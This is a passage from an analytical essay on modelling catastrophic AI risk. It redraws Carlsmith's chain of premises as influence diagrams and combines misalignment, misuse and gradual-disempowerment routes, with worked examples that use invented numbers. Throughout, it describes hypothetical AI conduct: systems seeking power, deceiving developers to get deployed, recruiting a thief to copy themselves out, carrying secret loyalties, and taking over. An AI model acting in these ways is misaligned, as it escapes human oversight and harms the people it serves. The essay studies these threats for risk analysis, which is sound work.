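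The diagram also includes few decisions that the public could take a side on. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that analyses of catastrophic AI risk are generally hard to use for choosing between precautions or policies. MTAIR includes safety research, but those nodes represent rival technical programmes that few voters could choose between. Barrett and Baum's review boards are a better model for this part, since people can support or oppose a law that creates one. A researcher could add such a board to the MTAIR modules, with arrows to nodes for whether a risky project goes ahead and whether its developers have to contain the system they build.

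## Redrawing a chain of premises as an influence diagram

An interviewee who says that companies will ignore the warning signs until it's too late has described a cause of catastrophe that isn't one of Carlsmith's six premises. Carlsmith discusses warning signs in the text that supports the premises. To redraw his argument as an influence diagram, a researcher has to find such causes, give each one a node and work out what it affects. The redrawing takes six steps: sort the premises by type, split the compound ones, add the causes from the text, draw the arrows, fill in the probabilities, and check that the total probability still matches Carlsmith's.

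### Sorting and splitting the premises

Some premises describe events, which happen at a particular time. Others describe lasting conditions, which can affect many events. Still others compare two quantities or judge how good or bad an outcome is.

| Premise | Type | What to draw |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Standing condition | Whether capable planning systems are possible and affordable by a given date |
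| Incentives | Standing condition | The rewards for building such systems, and the rewards for deploying them |
| Alignment difficulty | Comparison | How hard it is to build a safe system, and how hard it is to build an unsafe one that still looks attractive |
| Harmful power-seeking | Event | Whether systems seek power, and how much damage they do |
| Disempowerment | Event | Whether nearly everyone loses power for good |
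| Catastrophe | Partly a value judgement | What happens afterwards, and a diamond for how good or bad it is |

The comparison between the difficulty of building safe systems and that of building unsafe ones needs the most work. The gap could widen because safe systems become harder to build or because unsafe ones become easier. Better safety research would help with the first problem, and limiting access to powerful chips would help with the second, so each difficulty needs its own node. The gap causes no harm until a developer deploys an unsafe system, so the diagram needs a node for deployment too.

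The catastrophe premise combines a forecast with an ethical judgement. Two people could agree that AI systems would run the world and leave everyone comfortable, yet disagree about whether that would be a catastrophe. If the diagram has only one node for both, an analyst can't tell whether an interviewee disagrees with the experts about what would happen or about how bad it would be.

A compound premise needs to be split if people could accept one part and reject another. A government might have incentives to build a dangerous system but keep it in a laboratory, so incentives to build and incentives to deploy need separate nodes. Harmful power-seeking requires that a system meets a situation that leads it to seek power, and that the damage from all such systems exceeds $1 trillion. An interviewee might well believe that systems will seek power but that engineers will stop them in time, so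 the behaviour and the damage also need separate nodes. Few interviewees will have a view on which situations trigger power-seeking, so the situation can stay in the behaviour node.

### Finding the missing causes and drawing the arrows

Carlsmith's *draft report on existential risk from power seeking ai* has sections on the number of developers, deception, the speed of AI progress, warning shots and competition for power, all of which could become nodes. His reasons for particular estimates also show where the arrows should go. He explains his 40 per cent estimate for disempowerment partly by the chance that AI will improve slowly, which would make a trillion-dollar failure less likely to grow into a complete loss of control. The diagram therefore needs an arrow from the speed of progress to disempowerment.

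A commenter on the draft summarised its reasoning as a series of points at which people would probably react. They would notice deception, and warning shots would make them afraid to deploy suspect systems. The response to early failures therefore affects more than one later event, which is hard to show in a list of premises.

The order of the premises is a poor guide to the arrows. Incentives come after feasibility in the chain, but the prospect of profit also pays for the research that makes such systems feasible. A better test is to imagine changing one factor, leaving the rest alone, and asking what else would change. A simple version of the diagram might have these arrows:

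- from "profit and rivalry" to "capable planning systems are feasible"
- from "profit and rivalry", "capable planning systems are feasible" and the two nodes for difficulty to "developers deploy unsafe systems"
- from "profit and rivalry" and "speed of AI progress" to "response to early failures"
- from "response to early failures" and "developers deploy unsafe systems" to "AI systems seek power and do great damage"
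- from "AI systems seek power and do great damage", "response to early failures" and "speed of AI progress" to "nearly everyone loses power for good"

To keep the list short, it treats power-seeking and damage as one node and leaves out what happens afterwards.

The researcher should then check which arrows are missing. This version has no arrow from the difficulty of building safe systems to the final loss of power, which implies that the difficulty no longer matters once the damage has happened. The panel should probably add that arrow, because engineers who couldn't build a safe system may also struggle to repair a dangerous one.

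A trillion-dollar disaster would also provoke a response, and that response needs a separate node with a later date to keep the diagram acyclic.

### Filling in the probabilities

The next step can change the answer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the first three premises hold and the response to early failures is equally likely to be weak or strong. Companies might respond weakly by patching the faults and carrying on, or governments might respond strongly by requiring outside testing before any further release.

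| Response | Chance of this response | Chance of high-impact failures | Chance that such failures would scale to disempowerment | Chance of the response, the failures and disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 95% | 70% | 33.25% |
| Strong | 50% | 35% | 10% | 1.75% |
| Average or total | | 65% | 40% | 35% |

The averages of 65 and 40 per cent match Carlsmith's estimates for harmful power-seeking and disempowerment. Multiplying them gives 26 per cent. But the chance that both events happen is the sum of the last column:

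0.5 × 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.35

The results differ because high-impact failures are much more common after a weak response. The two responses are equally likely at the start, but the response was weak in about 73 per cent of the futures with high-impact failures. Failures are also more likely to scale after a weak response. Once high-impact failures have happened, the chance of disempowerment is therefore 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or about 54 per cent. With the other premises unchanged, the probability of catastrophe is 6.9 per cent instead of 5.1 per cent.

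The chain itself is correct, since multiplying 65 per cent by 54 per cent gives the right answer of 35 per cent. The mistake was to enter 40 per cent, the average over all futures, instead of 54 per cent, the average over futures in which high-impact failures have happened. Someone can make this mistake while sincerely trying to assume the earlier premises, because no premise mentions the response to early failures or prompts them to consider what the failures would reveal about it.

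A shared cause can also lower the total. Suppose a strong response stops every system except those too capable for anyone to control. High-impact failures would then be rarer after a strong response but more likely to scale. If we swap the 70 and 10 per cent in the table, the probability of catastrophe falls to 3.4 per cent.

This does not show that Carlsmith's estimate was too low. He meant his 40 per cent to apply to a world in which the failures had already happened, and he may have allowed for what they would reveal. If he did, a faithful conversion would have to reproduce the 40 per cent. One way is to keep the 10 per cent for a strong response and reduce the 70 per cent for a weak one to about 51 per cent, which brings the total back to 5.1 per cent.

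If the final check shows that the total has changed, the researcher has to find out which estimate changed and ask its author whether they meant the new figure. A corrected estimate justifies a new total, but a change nobody can explain is an error in the conversion.

Even when the total stays the same, the diagram is useful because it lets us calculate how the risk depends on the strength of the response, which we can't do from the six original numbers. With the faithful numbers, a response certain to be strong would reduce the risk to 0.7 per cent, and one certain to be weak would raise it to 9.6 per cent. Working through a small example like this is also a good way to find a missing cause, even in a diagram without probabilities.

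### Putting the premises into software

In 2023 the MTAIR project published an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, with about 150 parts, in Analytica, a program for building influence diagrams. Users set the probability of each of the six premises with a slider, and the program multiplies them. They can then combine the result with more general reasons for belief or doubt, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe have come true, and choose how much weight to give each.

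The model's central calculation is still the original chain of premises, although the model looks like a causal diagram. It has no node for a cause that affects two premises, such as the response to early failures. Much of the rest of the model consists of reasons to trust or doubt the argument rather than causes of catastrophe. Only the part based on the premises could go into an expert reference model, and it would need redrawing first.

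Research fellows from PIBBSS, an AI safety programme, made several criticisms of the model at a workshop with the team. One concerned the premise that AI systems cause a trillion dollars of damage. AI systems might take over quietly through manipulation and economic pressure, or gain their resources legally, without causing damage on that scale. Under the chain, this would count as a future without catastrophe because one premise had failed. An influence diagram can represent this case with an arrow straight from power-seeking to disempowerment.

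The fellows also found that the premise about alignment difficulty covers very different futures. In one, safe systems are hard to build, but a careful developer has one and uses it for defence while a reckless rival deploys an unsafe one. In another, every system is unsafe. Anyone estimating the chance of harmful power-seeking has to imagine all these cases, judge how likely each is and average them, usually without writing anything down. A node for "safe systems are available for defence" would make part of this calculation explicit.

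Several fellows suggested splitting the premise into the chance that someone builds a misaligned system and the difficulty of building an aligned one. They also wanted the model to show how detecting misalignment affects the decision to deploy, which a law could influence by requiring tests.

### Extracting the diagram with a language model

Redrawing an argument by hand is slow, so Meyer (2025) tried to automate it in a master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*. A language model first lists the factors in the text and the links between them. The program then turns each link into questions about probability, which the language model answers from the text. People can correct the structure before the probabilities are added.

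For Carlsmith's report, this produced 23 nodes, 29 arrows and over 100 probability questions. According to the chapter *AMTAIR*, the language model used Carlsmith's estimates where he gave them and inferred values elsewhere. One node, the decision to deploy a possibly misaligned system, has arrows from incentives and from deception by the AI. Its probability table gives a 90 per cent chance of deployment if incentives are strong and the AI is deceptive, and 30 per cent if neither is true. These are sensible causes to include, and the six premises don't show them separately. But none of Carlsmith's six estimates is a probability of deployment, so readers shouldn't treat such figures as his opinion.

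An excerpt printed in the chapter also fails the check on the total. It lists a 20.8 per cent chance of human disempowerment and a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe after disempowerment, which imply a catastrophe risk of about 20 per cent, but it gives that risk as 5 per cent. The 20.8 per cent is the product of the first three premises only, so it seems to be on the wrong node.

Meyer describes the validation as preliminary. Two people extracted diagrams by hand from Carlsmith's report and from a paper on the dangers of near-term AI. On the second paper they agreed closely about the main causes and links, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. This is some evidence that readers can extract causal structure from a text more reliably than probabilities. But much of the chapter's assessment of the program describes what a fuller test would probably find. The program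 was much faster than the people, taking under two minutes on the second paper when each of them needed four to six hours.

According to the thesis's *Discussion* chapter, the program can miss links that an author leaves implicit. For example, a passage might say that researchers could solve alignment with current methods, but that commercial pressure makes a technical solution insufficient. The program might record one claim about alignment and another about incentives without connecting them. Such mistakes matter a great deal because the link between two factors often changes the total. Automated extraction is therefore better for producing a first draft, which the researcher can check arrow by arrow against the text.

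### Adding time

A chain of premises also can't easily show which of two events comes first. An entry to an Open Philanthropy essay contest kept the main steps of Carlsmith's argument but gave each step a duration as well as a probability. Each run of the model draws random dates for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment and unrelated disasters, and records which comes first. The probabilities and dates came from a survey of people interested in AI risk.

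Adding the race lowered the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, as calculated from the survey answers, from 9.8 to 6.7 per cent. The probabilities of the steps stayed fixed, so the new structure caused the drop. The median respondent expected a catastrophe in the mid-2050s and a solution to alignment in 2060, so in a model that used only the medians, the solution would always come too late. But about a fifth of the responses put the solution first. When the model draws dates from the whole range, people solve alignment in time in some runs, and in others an unrelated disaster happens first.

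This reduction depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that alignment is a single discovery that removes all danger from the day it arrives, although in practice safety methods might work for some systems and fail for more capable ones. The second is that respondents did not already account for such a discovery when they estimated the probability of catastrophe. If some gave a low probability partly because they expected a solution in time, the race lowers the risk a second time for the same reason.

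The structure is still worth borrowing. Some interviewees will say that scientists will work out how to control AI before it becomes dangerous. To code this remark, an analyst needs a node for "safety methods are ready before developers deploy dangerous systems", with arrows leading to it from the speed of AI progress and from spending on safety research.

### Signs of a bad conversion

Several faults are visible without any special knowledge of AI:

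- **The stated total doesn't follow from the numbers.** *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, another chapter of Meyer's thesis, lists six premises with probabilities that multiply to 6.4 per cent but gives the total as 5 per cent.
- **The wording has drifted.** In the same list, the premise that certain systems will become possible and affordable by 2070 has turned into "Transformative AI development this century". A system can be possible without anyone building it, so these are different claims.
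- **The arrows simply follow the numbering of the premises.** If every node has one arrow in and one arrow out, the researcher has probably redrawn the chain without looking for shared causes.
- **A table contains only zeros and ones.** In Meyer's excerpt, disempowerment is certain if power-seeking reaches a certain scale and impossible otherwise. The two nodes probably describe the same event.
- **Nobody can say where a number came from.** The researcher should record whether each figure is the original author's, a panel's or a program's guess.
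- **A new cause changes the risk only because the averages no longer agree.** Suppose an analyst gives AI a 30 per cent chance of being feasible and an 80 per cent chance that someone builds it if so, which makes 24 per cent. She then adds a node for incentives, with a 60 per cent chance of being strong. If AI is feasible, the chance that someone builds it is 90 per cent with strong incentives and 5 per cent without. The total falls to about 17 per cent, but only because the new figures average 56 per cent instead of 80. She has changed her estimate and should say why.

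## Putting misalignment and misuse in one diagram

Even a careful diagram of Carlsmith's argument contains only one route to catastrophe, misaligned power-seeking. Suppose an interviewee says, "Some dictator will get hold of it, and then nobody will ever get rid of him." The diagram has no node for the dictator, so an analyst using it would count her fear as a mistake.

A diagram of misuse alone would be just as unfair to someone who fears runaway machines. Two separate diagrams wouldn't work either, because misalignment and misuse share causes and some scenarios involve both.

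### What each route needs

The table sets out, in general terms, what has to be in place for a catastrophe by either route.

| | Misuse | Misalignment | How to draw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A person, group or government | One AI system or many | Separate nodes |
| Intent | To kill, coerce or take power | An aim the AI's makers didn't intend | Separate nodes |
| Capability | The AI can do what the plan requires | The same | One shared node |
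| Access | The actor can use the AI, through an account, a theft or a job at the developer | The AI can reach computers, money or equipment | Separate nodes |
| Safeguards | The AI refuses harmful requests, and the developer watches for misuse | The developer tests the AI, watches it and can shut it down | A shared node for monitoring, separate nodes for the rest |
| Defence | Outsiders detect the attack, block it or limit the damage | The same | One shared node |
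| Scale of harm | From local damage to extinction or permanent loss of power | The same | Shared outcome nodes |

The routes become more alike as AI does more of the work. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI agent in early 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. Later that year, Anthropic found that AI had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a state-sponsored spying campaign. When people contribute little except the goal, misuse differs from misalignment mainly in the first two rows of the table.

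Shared nodes also show which precautions help with both routes. *AI-enabled coups*, which summarises a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, lists several that would also reduce the risk of AI takeover. They include audits of AI systems' actual goals, openness about their capabilities, monitoring, and security against tampering.

Alignment is harder to diagram because it can have opposite effects on the two routes. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that catastrophic misuse of AGI seems to require AGI that its operators can control. A would-be dictator can't rely on systems that ignore his orders. Making AI more obedient could therefore reduce the risk of misalignment but increase the risk of misuse, although the paper concludes that the size of this tradeoff depends on the context and needs empirical study.

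The diagram should divide alignment into two nodes, one for whether an AI does what its operators want and one for whether it refuses orders to do great harm. An interviewee who says, "We're safe as long as it does what we tell it," has considered only the first.

### Cases that belong to both routes

Many classifications separate misuse from misalignment by who had bad intentions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misuse as a user deliberately telling an AI to do harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as the AI knowingly doing harm against that intent. This division is practical for a developer, since stopping malicious people and stopping malicious AI require different measures. It works less well as the main division in a causal diagram, as three cases show.

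**A person tells an AI to seize power.** This begins as misuse. Most people would oppose the plan, so the person can't easily recruit others to monitor the AI and has to trust it. If the AI has its own aims, it may keep the power. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter asks how to classify a coup that a human leader starts and believes he controls, while the AI systems are using him and will eventually replace him.

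**A small group takes control with loyal AI.** Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. The report warns that AI could replace these people with systems that obey one person. Someone could also give the systems a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve a government while working for the head of the company that built them. Such systems would be misaligned from the government's point of view but aligned from the company head's. Taken literally, Google DeepMind's definitions count this case as neither misuse nor misalignment, because nothing happens against the developer's intent. Yet the report considers leaders of AI projects the most likely people to create secret loyalties.

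**Someone steals a model.** Even a thief who wants only money may remove the safeguards and supervise the model less well than the developer did, which would make both misuse and loss of control more likely. The AI could also start the theft itself. Google DeepMind's paper gives the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help copy it out of the developer's computers, and calls this a combination of misuse and misalignment.

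People can also easily read intentions into events afterwards. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that if people treat every harmful outcome as evidence of misalignment, then misalignment explains any failure and nobody can test the explanation. Outcomes alone don't show whether a system is aligned, since an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none.

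A single diagram can help analysts code interviews consistently. Suppose an interviewee says, "The generals will tell it to win, and it won't know when to stop." One analyst might file this under misuse, another under misalignment and a third under accidents. If the diagram has nodes for "officials order an AI to attack", "the AI goes beyond its orders" and "people can't stop it", all three can code the remark the same way without deciding who is to blame. The diagram still needs nodes for intent, because intent affects whether anyone makes an attempt, but it shouldn't be split into separate halves for misuse and misalignment.

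A short version of the combined diagram might have these arrows:

- from "competition between companies and states" to "developers' precautions" and "institutions hand decisions to AI"
- from "developers' precautions" to "people with harmful aims control a capable AI" and "an AI pursues aims nobody intended"
- from both of those nodes, and from "what AI can do", to "a major attack or bid for power"
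- from "a major attack or bid for power" and "society's defences" to "mass deaths" and "most people permanently lose power"
- from "institutions hand decisions to AI" to "most people permanently lose power"
- from "mass deaths" to "extinction" and "irreversible collapse"

The node "most people permanently lose power" has several parents because a dictator, an AI takeover or a gradual handover could each cause this outcome. If each node could have only one parent, the diagram would need a separate copy of this node for each route, and an analyst would have to guess which copy an interviewee meant by "we'll all end up as slaves".

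The stolen-model case needs two more arrows. One runs from the AI's aims to the theft, because the AI might recruit the thief. The other runs from the theft to the AI's behaviour, because the thief might be unable to supervise it. To avoid a loop, the researcher should use separate nodes for the AI's aims before the theft and its behaviour afterwards. The first case similarly needs a node for who holds power after the coup. People may also disagree about how much that matters. Some people discussing the coup report consider the possibility that rule by a human dictator would be only a tenth as bad as rule by AI.

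### What a shared cause adds to the numbers

An example with invented numbers shows why competition should be a single node with arrows to all the routes. Suppose the average risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent from misalignment, 3 per cent from misuse and 4 per cent from a structural route, such as the gradual handover of decisions. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe is:

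1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.115, or 11.5 per cent

Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of intense competition, which makes all three routes more dangerous.

| | Misalignment | Misuse | Structural | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense competition | 9% | 5% | 7% | 19.6% |
| No intense competition | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3.0% |
| Average | 5% | 3% | 4% | 11.3% |

The total falls slightly because two routes are now more likely to lead to catastrophe in the same future, which the total counts only once. The change is so small that someone interested only in the overall probability could ignore the shared cause in this example.

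Removing competition lowers the total risk from 11.3 to 3.0 per cent, which we could not have calculated from the three separate averages. Eliminating misalignment but leaving competition as it is lowers it only to 6.8 per cent. Three separate diagrams would nevertheless make misalignment look like the most important problem, because it has the highest average.

Evidence about one route is also evidence about the others. Competition is intense in 83 per cent of the futures in which misuse leads to catastrophe. If we learned that the world was on course for such a future, we should therefore raise our estimate of misalignment risk from 5 to 7.7 per cent. If the routes were independent, the estimate would stay at 5 per cent.

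These results depend on competition causing the higher risks. If reckless governments cause both the competition and the poor precautions, ending the competition alone would achieve less. Governments could also end the race by merging every company into one project, but *AI-enabled coups* warns that the danger of a coup is greater when one project is far ahead of its rivals. If such a merger left the risk from misuse at 5 per cent and the other two at 1 per cent each, the total would be 6.9 per cent instead of 3.0.

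The calculation also assumes that, for a given level of competition, the routes don't affect one another. But a successful coup might end a race that would otherwise have led to an AI takeover, or it might be the first stage of such a takeover. Reliable totals would require arrows for these possibilities. For coding interviews, the main benefit of the combined diagram is that it has a single place for a cause shared by all three routes, such as when someone says, "It's the race that will finish us."

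### Models of particular hazards

Several groups have recently built detailed models of how people could misuse AI, mostly for cyberattacks. The most developed come from the research organisation SaferAI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine scenarios, from fraud by amateurs to spying by the most capable states. They began with combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. With advice from four cybersecurity experts, they kept those that were realistic, historically common or likely to become worse with AI, and dropped near-duplicates.

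Each scenario is a Bayesian network, which is an influence diagram without decisions or values. It estimates the expected yearly damage by multiplying four quantities:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In such a model, small increases in several quantities can multiply into a large increase in damage. Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of the four quantities by half, the expected damage rises about fivefold, to about $101 million.

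To estimate each attack's chance of success, the team divided it into steps from a public catalogue of attackers' methods, generally including a step only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack. Nine of the 43 human experts the team approached supplied numbers for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model play five different experts to estimate AI's effects, and one human expert checked the estimates.

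In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. None of the four quantities was consistently the main reason. The model showed a decrease for state spying and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because of how the language model expressed its uncertainty. In the one scenario estimated by both human experts and the language model, their probabilities were close, but the language model's estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. In some comparisons, the increase in total damage was more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates as with the language model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

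*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, reports that the language model gave similar answers whichever of two benchmarks the team used to describe an AI's ability. This shows that the answers are consistent, but they could still all be too low.

Jackson and colleagues propose networks for a different purpose, to estimate whether AI has pushed a risk past the level society will tolerate. Their case study of phishing, in which criminals trick people with fake messages, lists possible nodes for attack, such as how well AI personalises messages, and matching nodes for defence, along with evidence that could inform them. They cite a test in which 54 per cent of people clicked on links in messages that AI had researched and written, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. But in the same study, an AI model recognised 97 per cent of phishing messages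 with no false alarms, a result that a diagram with only attack nodes would leave out.

Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026), in *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*, sort details from news reports of AI incidents into categories from European law and climate science, including the hazard, the people exposed to it and what makes them vulnerable. They then estimate how often these occur together. Their worked example is software that rejects job applicants because of their ethnicity. The method is a proof of concept, and it can't cover a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Factors that often appear in the same reports also need not cause one another.

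On the misalignment side, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control in Frontier* (2026) scores AI systems on several factors and multiplies the scores to measure how close a system is to conditions in which people could lose control of it. In simulations, the measure correlated with the risk of losing control at 0.57. That makes it useful for comparing systems, but it isn't a probability of catastrophe.

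### Whether these models could supply the misuse branch

The cyber models' structure would be a good start for the misuse branch. The number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage are all causes that lay people can understand, and Jackson and colleagues' defence nodes add something SaferAI's models lack. The branch doesn't need the models' fine detail, because few interviewees will distinguish the stages of breaking into a computer network. The simpler scenario in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI study, has only six parts.

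A researcher would have to add access and safeguards to the diagram, because Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use everything the AI can do. They suggest multiplying the result by the probability that an attacker gets such access. The researcher would also have to let defences change, because defenders in these models carry on as before while attackers improve. In practice, a wave of successful attacks would probably lead companies and governments to spend more on security.

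The numbers are much less useful, because they measure average economic damage. A certain loss of $1 million a year and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion have the same average, but only the second could be a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method is poor at handling rare, extreme losses and entirely new kinds of attack. It also treats many quantities as independent once the AI's ability is known. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls this assumption rarely justified, because an AI that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. The workshop behind that paper also warned that models that leave out some scenarios may give only a lower limit on total risk.

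For pandemics caused by people, even the structure is less certain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts have decades of recorded incidents to draw on, while experts on biological attacks must reason mostly about events that haven't happened. No shared catalogue of steps exists for such attacks, and a public diagram shouldn't provide one. Nodes such as "a group wants to cause a pandemic", "AI gives it expertise it lacked" and "health services contain the outbreak" are detailed enough to compare with interviews.

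None of SaferAI's nine scenarios includes a president or company head who uses loyal AI to take over a country, so a researcher who relied on these models alone would still have no node for the interviewee's fear of a dictator. The researcher could take that part of the branch from the coup report, with nodes for who commands the AI, whether soldiers and officials can still refuse orders, and whether anyone outside the project can inspect it.

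## Representing gradual and structural routes to catastrophe

Some interviewees will describe a gradual catastrophe with no dictator or rogue machine. One might say, "We'll lean on it a bit more every year until nobody can manage without it." The combined diagram has one node for this story, in which institutions hand decisions to AI, and a single arrow from there to a permanent loss of power. Researchers who take slow routes seriously describe much more, including self-reinforcing processes, which an acyclic diagram can't show directly.

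### Harm that nobody intends

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either a malicious user or a faulty system. They wanted analysts to also ask how AI changes the situation in which people make decisions, and how that situation affects AI.

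For example, AI might help a state find its rivals' hidden nuclear missiles. A rival that fears losing its missiles has a reason to use them early in a crisis, so AI could make nuclear war more likely even if no AI system takes part in the fighting.

The influence can also run the other way, as it did before a fatal Uber self-driving car crash in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. A different engineer would have faced the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

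Andrew Critch tells a more extreme story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies buy software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. Eventually the most automated companies trade mainly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, while selling people plenty of cheap goods. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and other things people need.

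Critch tells this story in three versions. Companies automate managers first in one and engineers first in another, and in the third the banks adapt and governments demand more reports. All three end the same way because competitive pressure drives them, so he thinks aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough. But Critch wrote the endings himself, so the stories illustrate his claim without testing it.

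### Drift, erosion and collapse

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts by observing that some goals are much easier to measure than others. Police can reduce reported crimes more easily than they can prevent crime, and a company can raise its customers' reported satisfaction more easily than it can improve their lives. It predicts that AI will make organisations far better at achieving the measurable goals, and that the results will drift away from what people wanted. For a while people will notice the drift and correct the measures. Later this work will become too complex for them, and they will give it to AI systems that also pursue measurable goals.

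Christiano thinks there may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will get richer for a while. He also describes a more sudden ending, in which AI systems that seek influence behave well as long as this helps them gain it, then fail together during a war or natural disaster. MTAIR based two of its outcome nodes on these stories.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden AI takeover, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks and lost jobs weaken institutions over time. A shock that society could once have survived then causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

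*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without a collapse. In its account, states have had reason to look after their citizens partly because they needed their labour, and that reason weakens as AI takes over the work. AI also produces more of the culture people consume, and officials rely on it for advice and to draft laws. Each loss makes the others harder to resist. For example, people with less economic power have less say in politics, and so less chance of winning laws that would protect their economic position.

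### Whether people could turn back

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), doubts that this process would disempower everyone. If AI does all the work, wages disappear, but the income goes to the people who own the capital. Governments could also tax any income that AI systems earned. He accepts that a few people might end up with most of the power, but he doesn't see why the leaders of a few powerful states and companies would compete so hard that they lost control too, especially if truthful AI systems warned them. He guesses that disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

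Davidson also thinks a slow problem is easier to solve, because people can study it as it develops and use AI to help. He questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad if the AI is aligned and decides better than people do.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes nearly the opposite view in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He considers gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if developers succeed in aligning AI with its users, because people will voluntarily give AI more and more power.

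This disagreement is partly about whether formal ownership or authority keeps its value. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the monarch's name, but the monarch doesn't decide how to spend it. A company's human owners could end up in a similar position. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so their history is poor evidence that rulers can lose control without noticing.

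*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) is mainly about resistance. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only feedback loops that make matters worse. New technology has often provoked organised opposition, from the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, to the American screenwriters who struck in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Countries also differ in their laws and labour protections, so disempowerment could advance in one country and stall or reverse in another.

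These examples show that people resist, but not that they succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Christiano and Critch both expect resistance and explain why it might fail. Christiano thinks states that slow down will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. In one of Critch's versions, governments can't shut the companies down without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Whether resistance succeeds therefore depends largely on whether a country that limits its use of AI can compete economically and militarily with countries that don't. An expert reference model needs a node for public resistance, and it should mark the arrow from that node to "people regain influence" as disputed.

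### What researchers have measured

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that might lead users to form distorted beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations but were more common when users discussed personal matters such as relationships. Conversations with the potential to disempower users in these ways became more common over time.

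Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. Training models to earn high ratings could therefore make the problem worse, which would be a small feedback loop of the kind these theories describe. But the study measured risks to individual users, so it doesn't show that society is losing control of its institutions.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a mathematical model of such a loop. People who delegate tasks to AI lose skill, and less skilled people have more reason to delegate. With *H* for human skill and *D* for the share of tasks delegated, both between 0 and 1, skill changes at this rate:

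α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The first part is learning, which requires practice and is faster for people who already have some skill, and the second is forgetting. The constants α and β set their respective speeds, and ε = 0.01 allows people to relearn a skill they have lost completely.

In simulations, average skill stayed above 0.80 as long as AI had less than 80 per cent of human experts' ability. It fell to 0.59 when AI reached 85 per cent and to 0.16 at 90 per cent. Requiring people to do a fifth of tasks without AI preserved 92 per cent more skill than the baseline. Park and colleagues also fitted the learning equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The equation fitted well, but they used internet adoption in place of delegation, so the result is weak evidence about AI.

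Park and colleagues call the loss of skill nearly irreversible because recovery would take roughly 1/(αε), or 100/α with ε = 0.01. But relearning speeds up as skill returns. Under the same equation, people who stopped delegating completely would go from no skill to half the maximum in about 4.6/α, less than a twentieth of that time. In this model, the loss lasts mainly because people keep delegating.

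A diagram also needs separate nodes for whether people could do the work themselves and whether they can change how AI does it, because people can influence work they lack the skill to do. Patients who can't perform surgery, for example, can still sue a surgeon or vote for stricter hospital rules.

### Why these routes are hard to draw

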